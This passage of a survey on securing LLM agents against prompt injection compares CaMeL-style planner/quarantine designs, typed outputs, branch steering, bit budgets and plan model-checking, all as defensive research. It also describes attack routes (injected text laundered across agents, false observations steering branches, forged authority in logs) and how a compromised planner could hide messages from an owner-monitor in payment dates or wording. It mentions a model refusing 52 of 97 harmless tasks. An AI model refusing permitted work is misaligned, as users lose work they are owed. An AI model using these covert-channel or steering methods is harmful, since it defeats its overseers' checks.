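The interpreter enforces the separation by not letting the message to another agent depend on the output of any tool. An orchestrator that pasted the summary into the message would get an error. The interpreter also keeps the provenance labels on variables when they move between agents, so policies such as "only staff may receive applicant data" still apply in the receiving agent. The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity, because the user's request fixes the top agent's program and so every message it could send. Each message fixes the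 program of the agent that receives it, and so on down the tree. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of these programs runs (branch steering).

In practice, the first rule has a gap that multi-CaMeL inherits from CaMeL's interpreter, which misses some indirect dependencies. If a program changes a variable only when an invoice contains a certain word, and the word is absent, the variable still counts as trusted even though its value depends on the invoice. The program could then put that value in a message.

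The safety proof also covers only trees of agents that start each task fresh. Agents that share a message queue or keep conversation history would need further rules, because old tool output could come back as trusted context. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem in long-term memory, where the record of a text's source can disappear before a later task uses the text.

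The two channels do not restrain a compromised orchestrator, because it can write the attacker's address into the message itself, just as a compromised privileged model can write it into a CaMeL program. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes a stricter standard, under which an agent must be unable to exceed its delegated authority even if an attacker controls everything its model writes. To meet it, the company would again need limits outside the orchestrator's control, such as the owner's list of suppliers.

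### What the fix achieves and what it costs

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which takes AgentDojo's tasks and divides the tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked cases for each model and setting, and measured completed tasks separately on 97 tasks without attacks. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. The other results were:

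| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks solved, no CaMeL | Tasks solved, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks solved, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
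| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

The 0.2% comes to about nine successful attacks in 4,745 cases, and all of them used boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send Dora and Eve feedback about their websites. The orchestrator copied the text of Dora's site, in quotation marks, into a message to the Slack agent. The text included an instruction to send a link to someone called Alice. The Slack agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the instruction despite the quotation marks.

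Nine attacks is a small measured benefit, so the argument for multi-CaMeL depends more on the proof than on the benchmark. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, which shows that the benchmark's attacks are not the strongest possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of general robustness, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested.

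Switching from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL reduces task completion slightly for the strongest models and substantially for the others. On average, the share of tasks solved fell by about 9 points, and GPT-4.1 lost more than a third of the tasks it could still solve with CaMeL in each agent. Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting resembled a security test. It solved 84.4% of the remaining 45 with either form of CaMeL and 91.1% without CaMeL. In AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL in each agent lowered the average score by 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2.

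Most failures occurred because the agents had to write their programs before seeing any data. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead. The orchestrator's program was already written, so it continued with the wrong records. The company's assistant could pay June's invoice instead of July's for the same reason.

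Some completed tasks also look doubtful. The paper presents a multi-CaMeL run of the task with Dora and Eve as a success. The orchestrator's privileged model couldn't see the websites, but it could have had the quarantined model write feedback on them. Instead, it wrote the feedback itself, including praise for Dora's clean design and informative content. Apart from the attacker's text, Dora's site contained only an email address and a sentence naming its owner.

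## If the artifact holds only numbers and fixed choices, what influence is left?

A planner that sees no untrusted data can't respond to its contents. Multi-CaMeL's orchestrator praised a website it had never seen, and an assistant with a fixed plan may pay June's invoice when the owner meant July's. One remedy is to give the planner a little information about the data in a format that can't hold a sentence.

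Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, propose a design of this kind. It keeps the dual-model split, but the quarantined agent may send the privileged agent four types of value:

- integers
- decimal numbers
- true-or-false values
- choices from a fixed list that the application's designer has vetted

The quarantined agent may not hand over free text, though it can still put it in an opaque variable. Jacob and colleagues enforce this ban with structured outputs, a feature of most model services that makes a reply fit a schema (a list of fields and their types). A reply can combine several values, but lists have to be short because a long list of numbers could encode text one character at a time.

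A single number needs a limit for the same reason, since an integer with thousands of digits could encode a whole memo. The paper's general definition allows any integer, though its examples use narrow ranges. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar interface that requires a minimum and a maximum for every number. That interface also allows free text, but only after the user has seen the question, the untrusted content and the proposed answer, and approved or edited that answer.

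In the bill-paying company, the quarantined model could report whether an email is an invoice, a credit note or a reminder, which supplier on the owner's list it concerns, and the amount. The planner could then handle a credit note correctly without reading the email.

### Three agents with and without the restriction

Jacob and colleagues built three agents in an ordinary version and a defended version:

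| Agent | Tasks solved, ordinary | Tasks solved, defended | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent has to search WebShop, a simulated store, and buy a product that fits a request. The attacker hides a false safety alert in one review of the right product to stop the agent from buying it. In the defended version, the quarantined agent reduces each review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

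The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with an attacker, who asks for the user's private calendar entries. The quarantined agent turns the email thread into a list of proposed time slots and stores the meeting description in an opaque variable.

The bug-fixing agent repairs software from 180 real bug reports, to which the attacker adds a request for an unrelated file. The quarantined agent picks one of 52 bug categories, estimates the size of the repair, and lists suspicious regions of code by file number and line number. Another agent uses these fields to write three repair plans. A judge model that has read the bug report then picks one, and only that plan's number crosses the boundary.

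How much performance drops depends on how much the task needs the original text. A few scores can replace a review when the task is choosing crackers, but a category and some line numbers leave out much of the explanation in a bug report, and the defended bug fixer lost 23 points.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since the injected text never reached the privileged agent. They apply only to the channels that the researchers closed. The privileged shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page, including the description, which the seller writes on a real marketplace. The calendar agent copies the attacker's meeting description into the user's calendar without reading it. The privileged agent can read that calendar, so the text could reach it in a later task unless the software records that a stranger wrote the entry. The test couldn't detect this because it gave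 each pair of people a single email thread.

### A false answer in a valid field

Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot contain an injected command. This seems right as long as the allowed range is narrow and the privileged agent treats the number only as a number. But a value can still select one of the commands the designer provided. For example, Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner could use a quarantined model to determine whether an email calls for scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding a message. A malicious sender can't add a fourth task, but may only need the planner to choose forwarding.

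A value can also be false. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model because they don't change the agent's task, and list deception as a limitation of their method.

Suppose a bad product has five honest reviews with support scores of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, for a median of 3. If the seller plants one review that scores 10, the median is still 3. With five planted reviews it rises to 7, and with six it reaches 10. The planted reviews don't need to contain an injection, because a quarantined agent that works correctly can still give ordinary fake praise a 10, since the review does support the product. Relevance scores don't help much, because the agent computes their median separately, so an off-topic review still counts fully toward the median for support.

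The median protects against a single hostile reviewer when there are enough honest ones. The company has no such protection when it reads an invoice, because there is only one. If the quarantined model wrongly classifies an invoice as new, the planner receives a valid answer and pays the invoice again.

### Whether fixed categories prevent false verdicts

Restricting the format might still help indirectly by making a model harder to mislead. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini as a security analyst. The model read records of network activity and had to classify each event, summarize it or recommend a response. Attackers write parts of such records, such as the web address they request, so they can insert messages to the model.

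The researchers used synthetic records, with 120 malicious ones in each test. They compared a plain prompt with three defenses. One marked the fields as untrusted data, and the other two added either a keyword filter or a fixed set of permitted answers to that marking. The table shows how often the attack got the model to dismiss or play down a malicious event:

| Defense | Classification, with a forged message from an administrator | Summaries, with imitated formatting | Average over all attacks and tasks |
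|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

Fixed answers gave the lowest average, but in classification they did worse against forged authority than marking the fields alone (33% versus 15%). That difference is larger than the margin of error, which is 7 to 9 points for each figure. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model swayed by the forged message is more likely to choose "benign" when it has few options. They didn't test this explanation, and because the result comes from one small model, I would not expect the increase to hold generally.

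It is safer to conclude that a fixed format keeps stray text out of the answer but does little to make the answer true, because the model has already read the attacker's message by the time it picks a category. GPT-4o-mini already resisted every crude order to ignore its instructions when classifying events, and a newer model might also resist the forged message better. That improvement would come from the model rather than the schema.

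### Branch steering

False answers matter most when a program uses them to decide what to do next. Programs for agents that operate a computer through its screen need many such decisions, because the planner can't predict which windows or notices will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes a complete program, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, before any model views the screen. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined call checks the description against a condition, such as whether a login page is open, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

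These programs are much longer than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo. The averages per plan were:

| | AgentDojo tasks | Computer tasks, basic method | Computer tasks, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The improved method has the planner observe and verify before acting. This made the system far more useful but less secure, since an attacker may be able to influence any of the 24 branches in the last row by deceiving a quarantined model.

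The researchers measured usefulness on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in real applications such as a browser and a spreadsheet program. They report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone with a limit of 15 steps, solved 109 tasks. With the separate planner, the system solved 62 of those 109 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. It solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience without a reliable way to pick the best attempt.

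The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, but this compares three attempts with the separate planner to one attempt without it. On the first attempt, UI-TARS solved 51 tasks with the planner and 60 without it. Stronger planners should narrow the gap. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts and the weakest two solved 4.

In a branch-steering attack, the attacker controls part of the screen, such as an advertisement, and makes it look like something the program checks for. The quarantined model returns a false observation, and the interpreter takes a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Control-flow integrity still holds, because every action was in the plan. Foerster and colleagues used this attack to send the agent to an attacker's website by exploiting a routine step found in most browsing plans.

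They expect serious harm to be harder to cause. To steal money this way, an attacker would need a plan that already includes a transfer and at least two false observations that fit together. But the company's plan does include a transfer, and one false observation may be enough to make it pay a bill twice. If the check for whether the company has already paid an invoice falsely returns "no", the interpreter takes the branch that pays.

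Foerster and colleagues then tried to catch false observations by cross-checking them. One check compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and another added a second vision model that examined the screenshot. The structural check caught 6 of 10 attacks. The combined check caught 5 of 10, but those attacks were more advanced, so the results don't show which check is better. With only ten runs each, the true rates could also be far from those observed.

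The two checks raised false alarms on 4 and 3 of 17 harmless tasks, mostly because they flagged genuine notices on web pages as fake. Neither check caught an attack that altered the pixels of an advertisement. The combined check also raised the system's total token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent, which is a lot of extra computation for catching about half of the attacks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) later measured the problem on a larger scale. Across 74 attack configurations, branch steering succeeded 87.8% of the time against the program-writing design and 90.5% against an ordinary agent that decides one step at a time. Fixing the plan in advance therefore gave almost no protection against this kind of attack.

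The COBRA defense gives each branch its own limits before the agent sees any untrusted content. These limits specify which sites and tools the branch may use and which values it may send. Software outside the models checks each outgoing request against them. If the planner can tell that a decision to act would rest on an untrusted observation alone, it asks the user before committing to the plan. None of the 199 attack tests succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of its usefulness on tasks without an attack.

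The same team designed the benchmark and the defense, and each group of attacks targets a protection that COBRA has, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Zingrillo and colleagues also state that COBRA does not verify whether a branch condition is true or count the agent's permitted requests. Limits on each branch could stop the company from paying a stranger's account, but a false observation could still lead it to pay Acme twice.

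### Exempting small values from the rules

FIDES normally blocks consequential actions once its planner has read untrusted text, but Costa and colleagues describe an optional exemption based on data type. FIDES can add a value's type to its label and rank types by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false values up to fixed lists and then free text. A policy can then let the planner act on an untrusted true-or-false value but still block the planner from acting after it reads untrusted text.

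In their example, the user wants a calendar entry if any of three recent emails requests a meeting:

1. A quarantined model answers whether there is such a request, and the planner looks at the answer.
2. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable.
3. The planner passes the variable to the calendar without reading it.

Costa and colleagues reason that a single true-or-false value is unlikely to cause a prompt injection. That is plausible, and a false "yes" in this case only adds an unwanted meeting. The same exemption would be dangerous if "yes" released a payment, so a sensible policy would depend on the action as well as the type. The published FIDES results don't show how well the exemption works, because the tested version left out the mechanism that forces answers into a type. Costa and colleagues found that mechanism unnecessary for most AgentDojo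 tasks.

Garby and colleagues object that the exemption is hard to audit. When a policy lets a small value through, nothing in that run shows whether the value is the harmless answer the designer intended or a leak. For example, a planner might have the quarantined model classify an invoice as urgent or not, then send an email that depends on the answer. If the quarantined model has also read a confidential file, its "yes" could reveal one bit of information about that file to the email's recipient. The log would contain the same "yes" whether or not it leaked anything.

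Their own language requires the program to state explicitly where it reclassifies untrusted data as trusted. They prove that this reclassification leaves the protection of secrets intact. The explicit statements give an auditor a list of places to inspect, which is an improvement over a general exemption, but the auditor still can't tell from a reclassified value whether it is true.

Repeated questions make the problem worse. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to operate a computer, they had to let the planner see true-or-false answers so it could choose between branches. They noticed that a planner could reconstruct hidden text by asking enough yes-or-no questions about it, so they capped each task at 70 function calls and reuse of each variable at five. Seventy yes-or-no answers would still be enough to spell out ten characters.

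*Trident* replaces such caps with a budget measured in bits. Each answer from the quarantined model uses as many bits as its range can carry, so a choice among eight options uses three. Failed queries and blocked actions count against a second budget, because an attacker can cause them deliberately and the planner learns something from each. If the two budgets total 10 bits, the attacker can select among at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of observable actions, with the trusted inputs and the models' randomness held fixed. The paper includes a machine-checked proof of this limit.

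The budget limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose from, and separate rules limit how bad those outcomes can be. In the paper's main example, a caterer's email can lead the agent to pay the wrong one of the three vendors on file. It can't introduce a new account, because the account number comes from the company's own records, and a rule caps the payment at $5,000. On 45 tasks that require the agent to read untrusted data, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person was available to review requests.

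### GitHub's safe outputs

The designs so far protect a privileged planner from a quarantined model's output. GitHub's Agentic Workflows use structured requests in the opposite direction, to protect a software project from the AI agent working on it. The agent can read the project and propose changes, such as a new bug report or a code fix. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to misuse legitimate channels, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* allows for an attacker who can make a compromised component do anything its privileges allow. This threat model is close to the case of a compromised planner.

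The agent has permission to read the project but not to change it. It records its requests in a structured form called safe outputs, and the software holds them until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks whether the workflow allows each type of request, whether there are too many, and whether the content includes secrets or other unwanted material. A separate job with the necessary permission carries out the requests that pass. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default limits include one new issue (a bug report or task) and one comment per run, and whoever sets up the workflow can change them.

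This executor is a program that performs only a short list of operations, so a hostile request can't make it do anything else. But GitHub's forms are much looser than the ones Jacob and colleagues use. The body of a new issue can contain from 20 to 65,000 characters of free text, and a proposed fix contains code. A compromised agent could write a convincing but false bug report, and the job would publish it.

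The text may also reach another agent. If a workflow allows it, one type of request assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, and another starts other workflows with inputs that the first agent supplies. A compromised agent could try to influence the next one through an issue's text, much as the job applicants' data influenced the notification agent in the CaMeL example. *Under the hood* gives no attack success rates, so there is little evidence on how often this would work.

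A cautious project could allow only requests without free text, such as setting an issue's type. The agent would lose most of its usefulness, and if compromised, it could still label a serious security bug as a feature request.

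## Could an artifact carry a hidden message, and who would read it?

An agent that can only set an issue's type could still hide a signal in its choice of type, and an onlooker who knows the agent's signaling code could read it. Hiding a message inside something innocent is called steganography. Unlike encryption, which hides only a message's content, steganography also hides its existence.

### Two prisoners and a computer bill

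The usual illustration is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in the 1980s. In the version in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape, but the warden reads every message between them and will stop the exchange if anything looks suspicious. They need a shared key and two procedures that use it, one to embed a secret in an innocent-looking message and one to extract it. A permitted exchange that also carries a secret in this way is a steganographic channel. In the bill-paying company, a compromised planner would be Alice, the owner would be the warden, and Bob could be anyone who later sees the artifact or its effects.

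*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a similar problem in which the message need not be text. A customer runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program can encode data in the bill that its owner has to receive. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". The program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can observe the effect on the machine's performance. Lampson called this second route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

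He also pointed out that a customer who gets bad results has evidence of them, while a leak usually leaves no sign. His remedy, masking, lets the customer determine everything the program puts into such channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, much as a company issues a purchase order. For the assistant, masking could mean that ordinary software sets each payment date without input from the planner.

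### How much a message can hide

Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how well a message is hidden in 1998. It compares two probability distributions. P_C(x) is the probability that an honest sender produces artifact x, and P_S(x) is the probability that a sender with a secret produces it. The measure is the relative entropy between them:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ ( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

The sum runs over all possible artifacts. D is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

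Suppose an honest planner pays 90% of invoices on the due date and 10% a day early. A compromised planner could send one bit per payment by choosing between those two days. Encrypted bits look random, so about half of its payments would be early, and D would be 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per payment. An owner who knew the normal pattern could detect this by investigating whenever at least 5 of 20 payments were early. This rule would miss the code 0.6% of the time and raise a false alarm about an honest planner 4.3% of the time.

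The planner could avoid detection by keeping early payments at 10%. But it could then send at most about 0.47 bits per payment, so a four-digit PIN would take at least 29 payments instead of 14.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, treats this as an optimization problem in which the sender chooses the highest-rate code whose D stays below a chosen limit. He argues that below a certain rate, a monitor that sees only the agents' behavior can do no better than chance. The paper has only placeholder results for the experiment that would find this rate, so it gives no practical threshold.

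If text with a hidden message has exactly the same distribution as ordinary text, no statistical test can reliably detect the message, as *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) explains. Yan and colleagues compare six methods of hiding messages in text from language models, all with security proofs, and four of them leave the model's distribution unchanged. Studies from 2026, including *Despite Instructions*, found that current agents can hide messages in ordinary text. The company therefore shouldn't rely on detecting hidden messages.

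### The three possible readers

A hidden message can't steer anything until someone extracts it. According to *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), the receiver in the secure schemes must share a secret key with the sender and have at least a partial model of what the sender would normally write. An honest executor doesn't have the key, so if the planner hides "pay the attacker" in the phrasing of a plan to pay Acme, the executor still pays Acme.

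The executor could read the message if it were compromised too. Someone might have poisoned the training of both models so that the executor treats a certain phrase as a signal. The plan would then look harmless to a reviewer while the executor did something else. A compromised executor can already misuse its permissions without a signal, but a hidden message could give it information it lacks, such as which large invoice has just arrived. Limits that neither model can change, such as a list of approved payees enforced by the bank, would still apply.

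The message could also pass through an honest executor to another compromised component. For example, the executor might copy a note from the plan into the company's ledger, where a compromised reporting agent reads it at the end of the month. Lampson's rule is that if a confined program calls a second program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, because it could otherwise collect data and hand it over later. The company would therefore need to check who reads the ledger and whether the planner's notes survive from one task to the next.

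An outsider may be able to read a hidden message without help from any other component. If the planner encodes a PIN in the dates of payments to a supplier, the supplier can read it from its bank account. Replacing the executor with ordinary code doesn't prevent this, because the code will pay on whatever permitted date the planner chooses. The outsider learns a secret but doesn't gain control of the executor, so the damage depends on what the planner has read.

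### Wording that sways an honest model

An honest executor can't act on a message it can't decode, but the wording around the message might still affect it. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put an irrelevant story before a moral question and tried different paraphrases of each sentence in the story. With the original story, the model Qwen3-8B answered "no" with 94% probability. With one combination of paraphrases, it answered "yes" with 99.93% probability, even though the story kept its meaning and contained no instructions.

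They found such combinations by testing thousands of random versions and estimating how much each choice of wording moved the answer. The effects roughly added up, so many small ones in the same direction could produce a large one. Stronger models were affected too. Changing only the typos in a story moved GPT-5.6-terra's probability of answering "yes" from 31% to 87%. Wording that worked on one model often moved other models' answers in the same direction, so an attacker might be able to prepare it without access to the company's executor.

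These experiments used questions with two possible answers and nothing in the prompt to settle them, such as whether the model prefers 5 or 7. For the commercial models, the researchers also excluded cases where the answer was already nearly certain. An executor deciding whether to pay a plainly suspicious invoice may be much harder to sway. But when a decision is close, a compromised planner could influence it through phrasing alone, without a key or a compromised reader.

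### Plans reused as training data

A further risk arises if the company trains a cheaper executor on the planner's saved plans. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers prompted a "teacher" version of GPT-4.1 to have a favorite animal or tree, and had it produce data consisting only of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student named the teacher's favorite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative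 associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

Ordinary prose can transmit traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects and kept only the paraphrases that a judge model scored as faithful. Student models trained on paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than those trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The pattern was similar for eagles, but the effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls.

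Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that teacher and student don't have to share a base model, although it helps a great deal. They trained small Pythia models on number sequences and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
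|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The cause remains disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also produced it in a small Pythia model by training all the weights.

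Even yes-or-no judgments can carry a hidden signal if there are enough of them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote number sequences, and a judge biased toward an animal only marked which sequence in each pair it preferred. Training on these labels moved the student toward the judge's animal, and reversing the labels moved it away. Each label carries one bit, but a training run could use up to 30,000 pairs. The setup also favored transfer, because the researchers picked the sequences whose probability changed most when they gave the judge its bias.

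Inspecting the content of old plans would therefore not make them safe to train on. If the company uses the same base model for both components, training the new executor on a year of correct-looking plans from a compromised planner could give it some of the planner's preferences. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Using a different base model for the executor should weaken the transfer, but Tang and colleagues' results show that this may not eliminate it.

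In the subliminal learning experiments, training changed the student's weights. Gisler and colleagues trained the student on 10,000 examples, ten times over. Reading a plan doesn't change an executor's weights, so these results don't show that an executor would take on the planner's traits by reading one. Model hypnosis works without training, but it depends on wording that someone has searched for, whereas subliminal learning can come from whatever a biased teacher happens to write.

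### One standard form for each meaning

The company can remove many of these carriers without having to detect a hidden message. Ordinary software reads the planner's artifact, works out which permitted action it requests, and writes a new artifact in the one standard form for that action. "Pay Acme $480", "Acme is owed 480 dollars" and a polite paragraph with the same meaning all become the same short text. The planner's phrasing, spelling and punctuation never reach the executor, so the planner can signal only through its choice of action.

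*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) tested this on an agent that held a private record and sent messages choosing one of 16 routes. Software replaced each message with the fixed text for its route, or with a rejection if it couldn't identify one. The measured leakage of a secret bit from the record fell from 1.0000 to 0.000629 bits. The correct route didn't depend on the secret, so only routing mistakes could reveal it. The paper proves that the leak in this setup can't exceed twice the error rate, or about 0.028 bits at the observed error rate.

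A compromised planner could send tasks to the wrong place on purpose to signal a hidden message. With 17 possible outputs, one message could carry up to about 4.1 bits, but the planner would have to misroute some tasks, and somebody can check those decisions. Checking doesn't deter the planner when several choices are equally acceptable, as with payment dates, so the company should also have the software set the date. The planner could still signal by delaying its requests, unless the software processes them on a fixed schedule.

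Asking another language model to reword the artifact is a weaker defense. In *Despite Instructions*, the receiver recovered 98.8% of hidden messages without rewording and 45% with it. When the rewording began with the first exchange, three pairs of agents learned to communicate despite it, reaching 75% to 87.5% accuracy by the 60th round. Some rewrites also changed facts. A rewriting model can add signals of its own, as the dolphin experiment showed.

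Partial standardization also leaves places to hide a message. *CBCL* (2026) describes an agent language in which messages with the same structure always have identical bytes. This removes variation in spacing, but a planner might still express one request through two different structures. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) proposes a filter that removes invisible characters from an agent's outgoing text and puts structured fields in a fixed order. The filter can do this to every message because invisible characters and variations in field order have no legitimate use, but the choice of words can still carry a hidden message.

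The standard form should also leave out any field the executor doesn't need. Boix-Adsera and Tessler reversed one model's preference between two numbers by changing only the values in a block of request metadata, such as a priority level and a retry count. They suggest that if nobody can find and remove such cues from ordinary language, agents may have to communicate in a formal or semi-formal language to get safety guarantees.

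The drawback is that the planner can't explain anything. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* excludes receivers that need free text, which would rule out an agent that repairs software from a written bug report or answers a supplier's complaint. Someone also has to list every permitted meaning in advance. If Acme offers a discount for paying early and the form has no field for discounts, the planner can't pass on the offer, and the company pays Acme the full price.

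## What can be checked or proved, whoever wrote the plan?

A standard form works for requests the company can list in advance, such as paying an approved supplier. A longer plan won't fit on a form, but the company can still check it before running it. Ideally, the check gives the same protection whether the plan's author is honest or compromised.

George Necula developed this idea for ordinary programs in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Computers sometimes have to run code from strangers, such as a small program that filters network traffic inside the operating system. In Necula's scheme:

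1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that the code may read only certain parts of memory.
2. The author sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver works out from the code a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the code is safe, and checks that the proof establishes the formula.
4. If the proof is valid, the receiver runs the code.

A proof can be checked mechanically, even when it was hard to find. If someone alters the code in transit, the proof will usually no longer match it, and if it still matches, the altered code is safe too. The receiver has to trust the policy and the checking software, but not the author.

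The bill-paying company's policy could require every payment to go to an account on the owner's list. A poisoned planner then couldn't produce a valid proof for a plan that pays any other account. But no proof about the plan could show that Acme sent the invoice, because the plan doesn't contain that information.

### Checking a plan against rules

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plans as programs in restricted Python, which makes them easier to check. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check that takes place before any tool runs. The planner doesn't supply a proof. Instead, the software examines the plan itself:

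1. It breaks the program into steps, branches and loops.
2. It builds a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the possible moves between them.
3. It marks each point with the tool called there, the tools already called, and whether each input is tainted, meaning that it may come from an untrusted source.
4. A program called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule.

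If the search finds such a path, the software sends the planner a description of it and requests a repaired plan. Nothing has to be undone, because the plan has not started.

The rules use temporal logic, which can describe what must happen at every point, or before or after something else. One of the rules in *CaMeLoT* fits the invoice example:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

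AG means "at every point on every path". Whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. The rule would reject a plan that copies the account number from an invoice, but it would also reject an honest plan to pay the amount on an invoice. To allow the honest plan, the company could drop the condition on the amount and have the plan take the account number from the owner's list.

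Temporal logic is most useful for the order of steps. A compromised planner could pay an invoice before searching for duplicates, or skip the search. The company could rule out both with another formula of the same kind:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ search_duplicates_called)

CaMeL's own policies can't express this naturally because each one examines a single tool call.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules on an agent that handles security alerts. For each rule, they wrote an unsafe plan that broke it, such as one that cuts a computer off from the network before confirming that it is the right computer. *CaMeLoT* rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The checker can therefore catch deliberately bad plans, but because the researchers wrote each plan to break a known rule, the test doesn't show how many harmful plans the rules would miss.

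They also tried to reproduce CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo and could fully express 22 of them as rules on the plan. The other six depend at least partly on information available only while the plan runs, such as who can read a file. On the 97 ordinary tasks, 22 plans failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the other 75. This part of the study included no attacks, so it measures agreement with CaMeL rather than protection against attacks.

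*CaMeLoT* can also derive rules from the owner's request. A model picks requirements from a fixed set of types, such as "this action must happen" or "only these actions may happen", and ordinary code turns them into formulas. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this recovered exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks. Such rules could catch a plan that breaks no security policy but departs from the owner's request. The company should use a different model from the planner to pick the requirements, since a poisoned planner could leave out a requirement that its plan breaks.

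### What the rules miss

The rules cover the structure of a plan but not the values in it. *CaMeLoT* treats any value the planner writes directly into the program as trusted. A compromised planner could therefore satisfy the rule on `send_money` by writing in the attacker's account number, just as it could with a CaMeL policy that checks only where a value came from.

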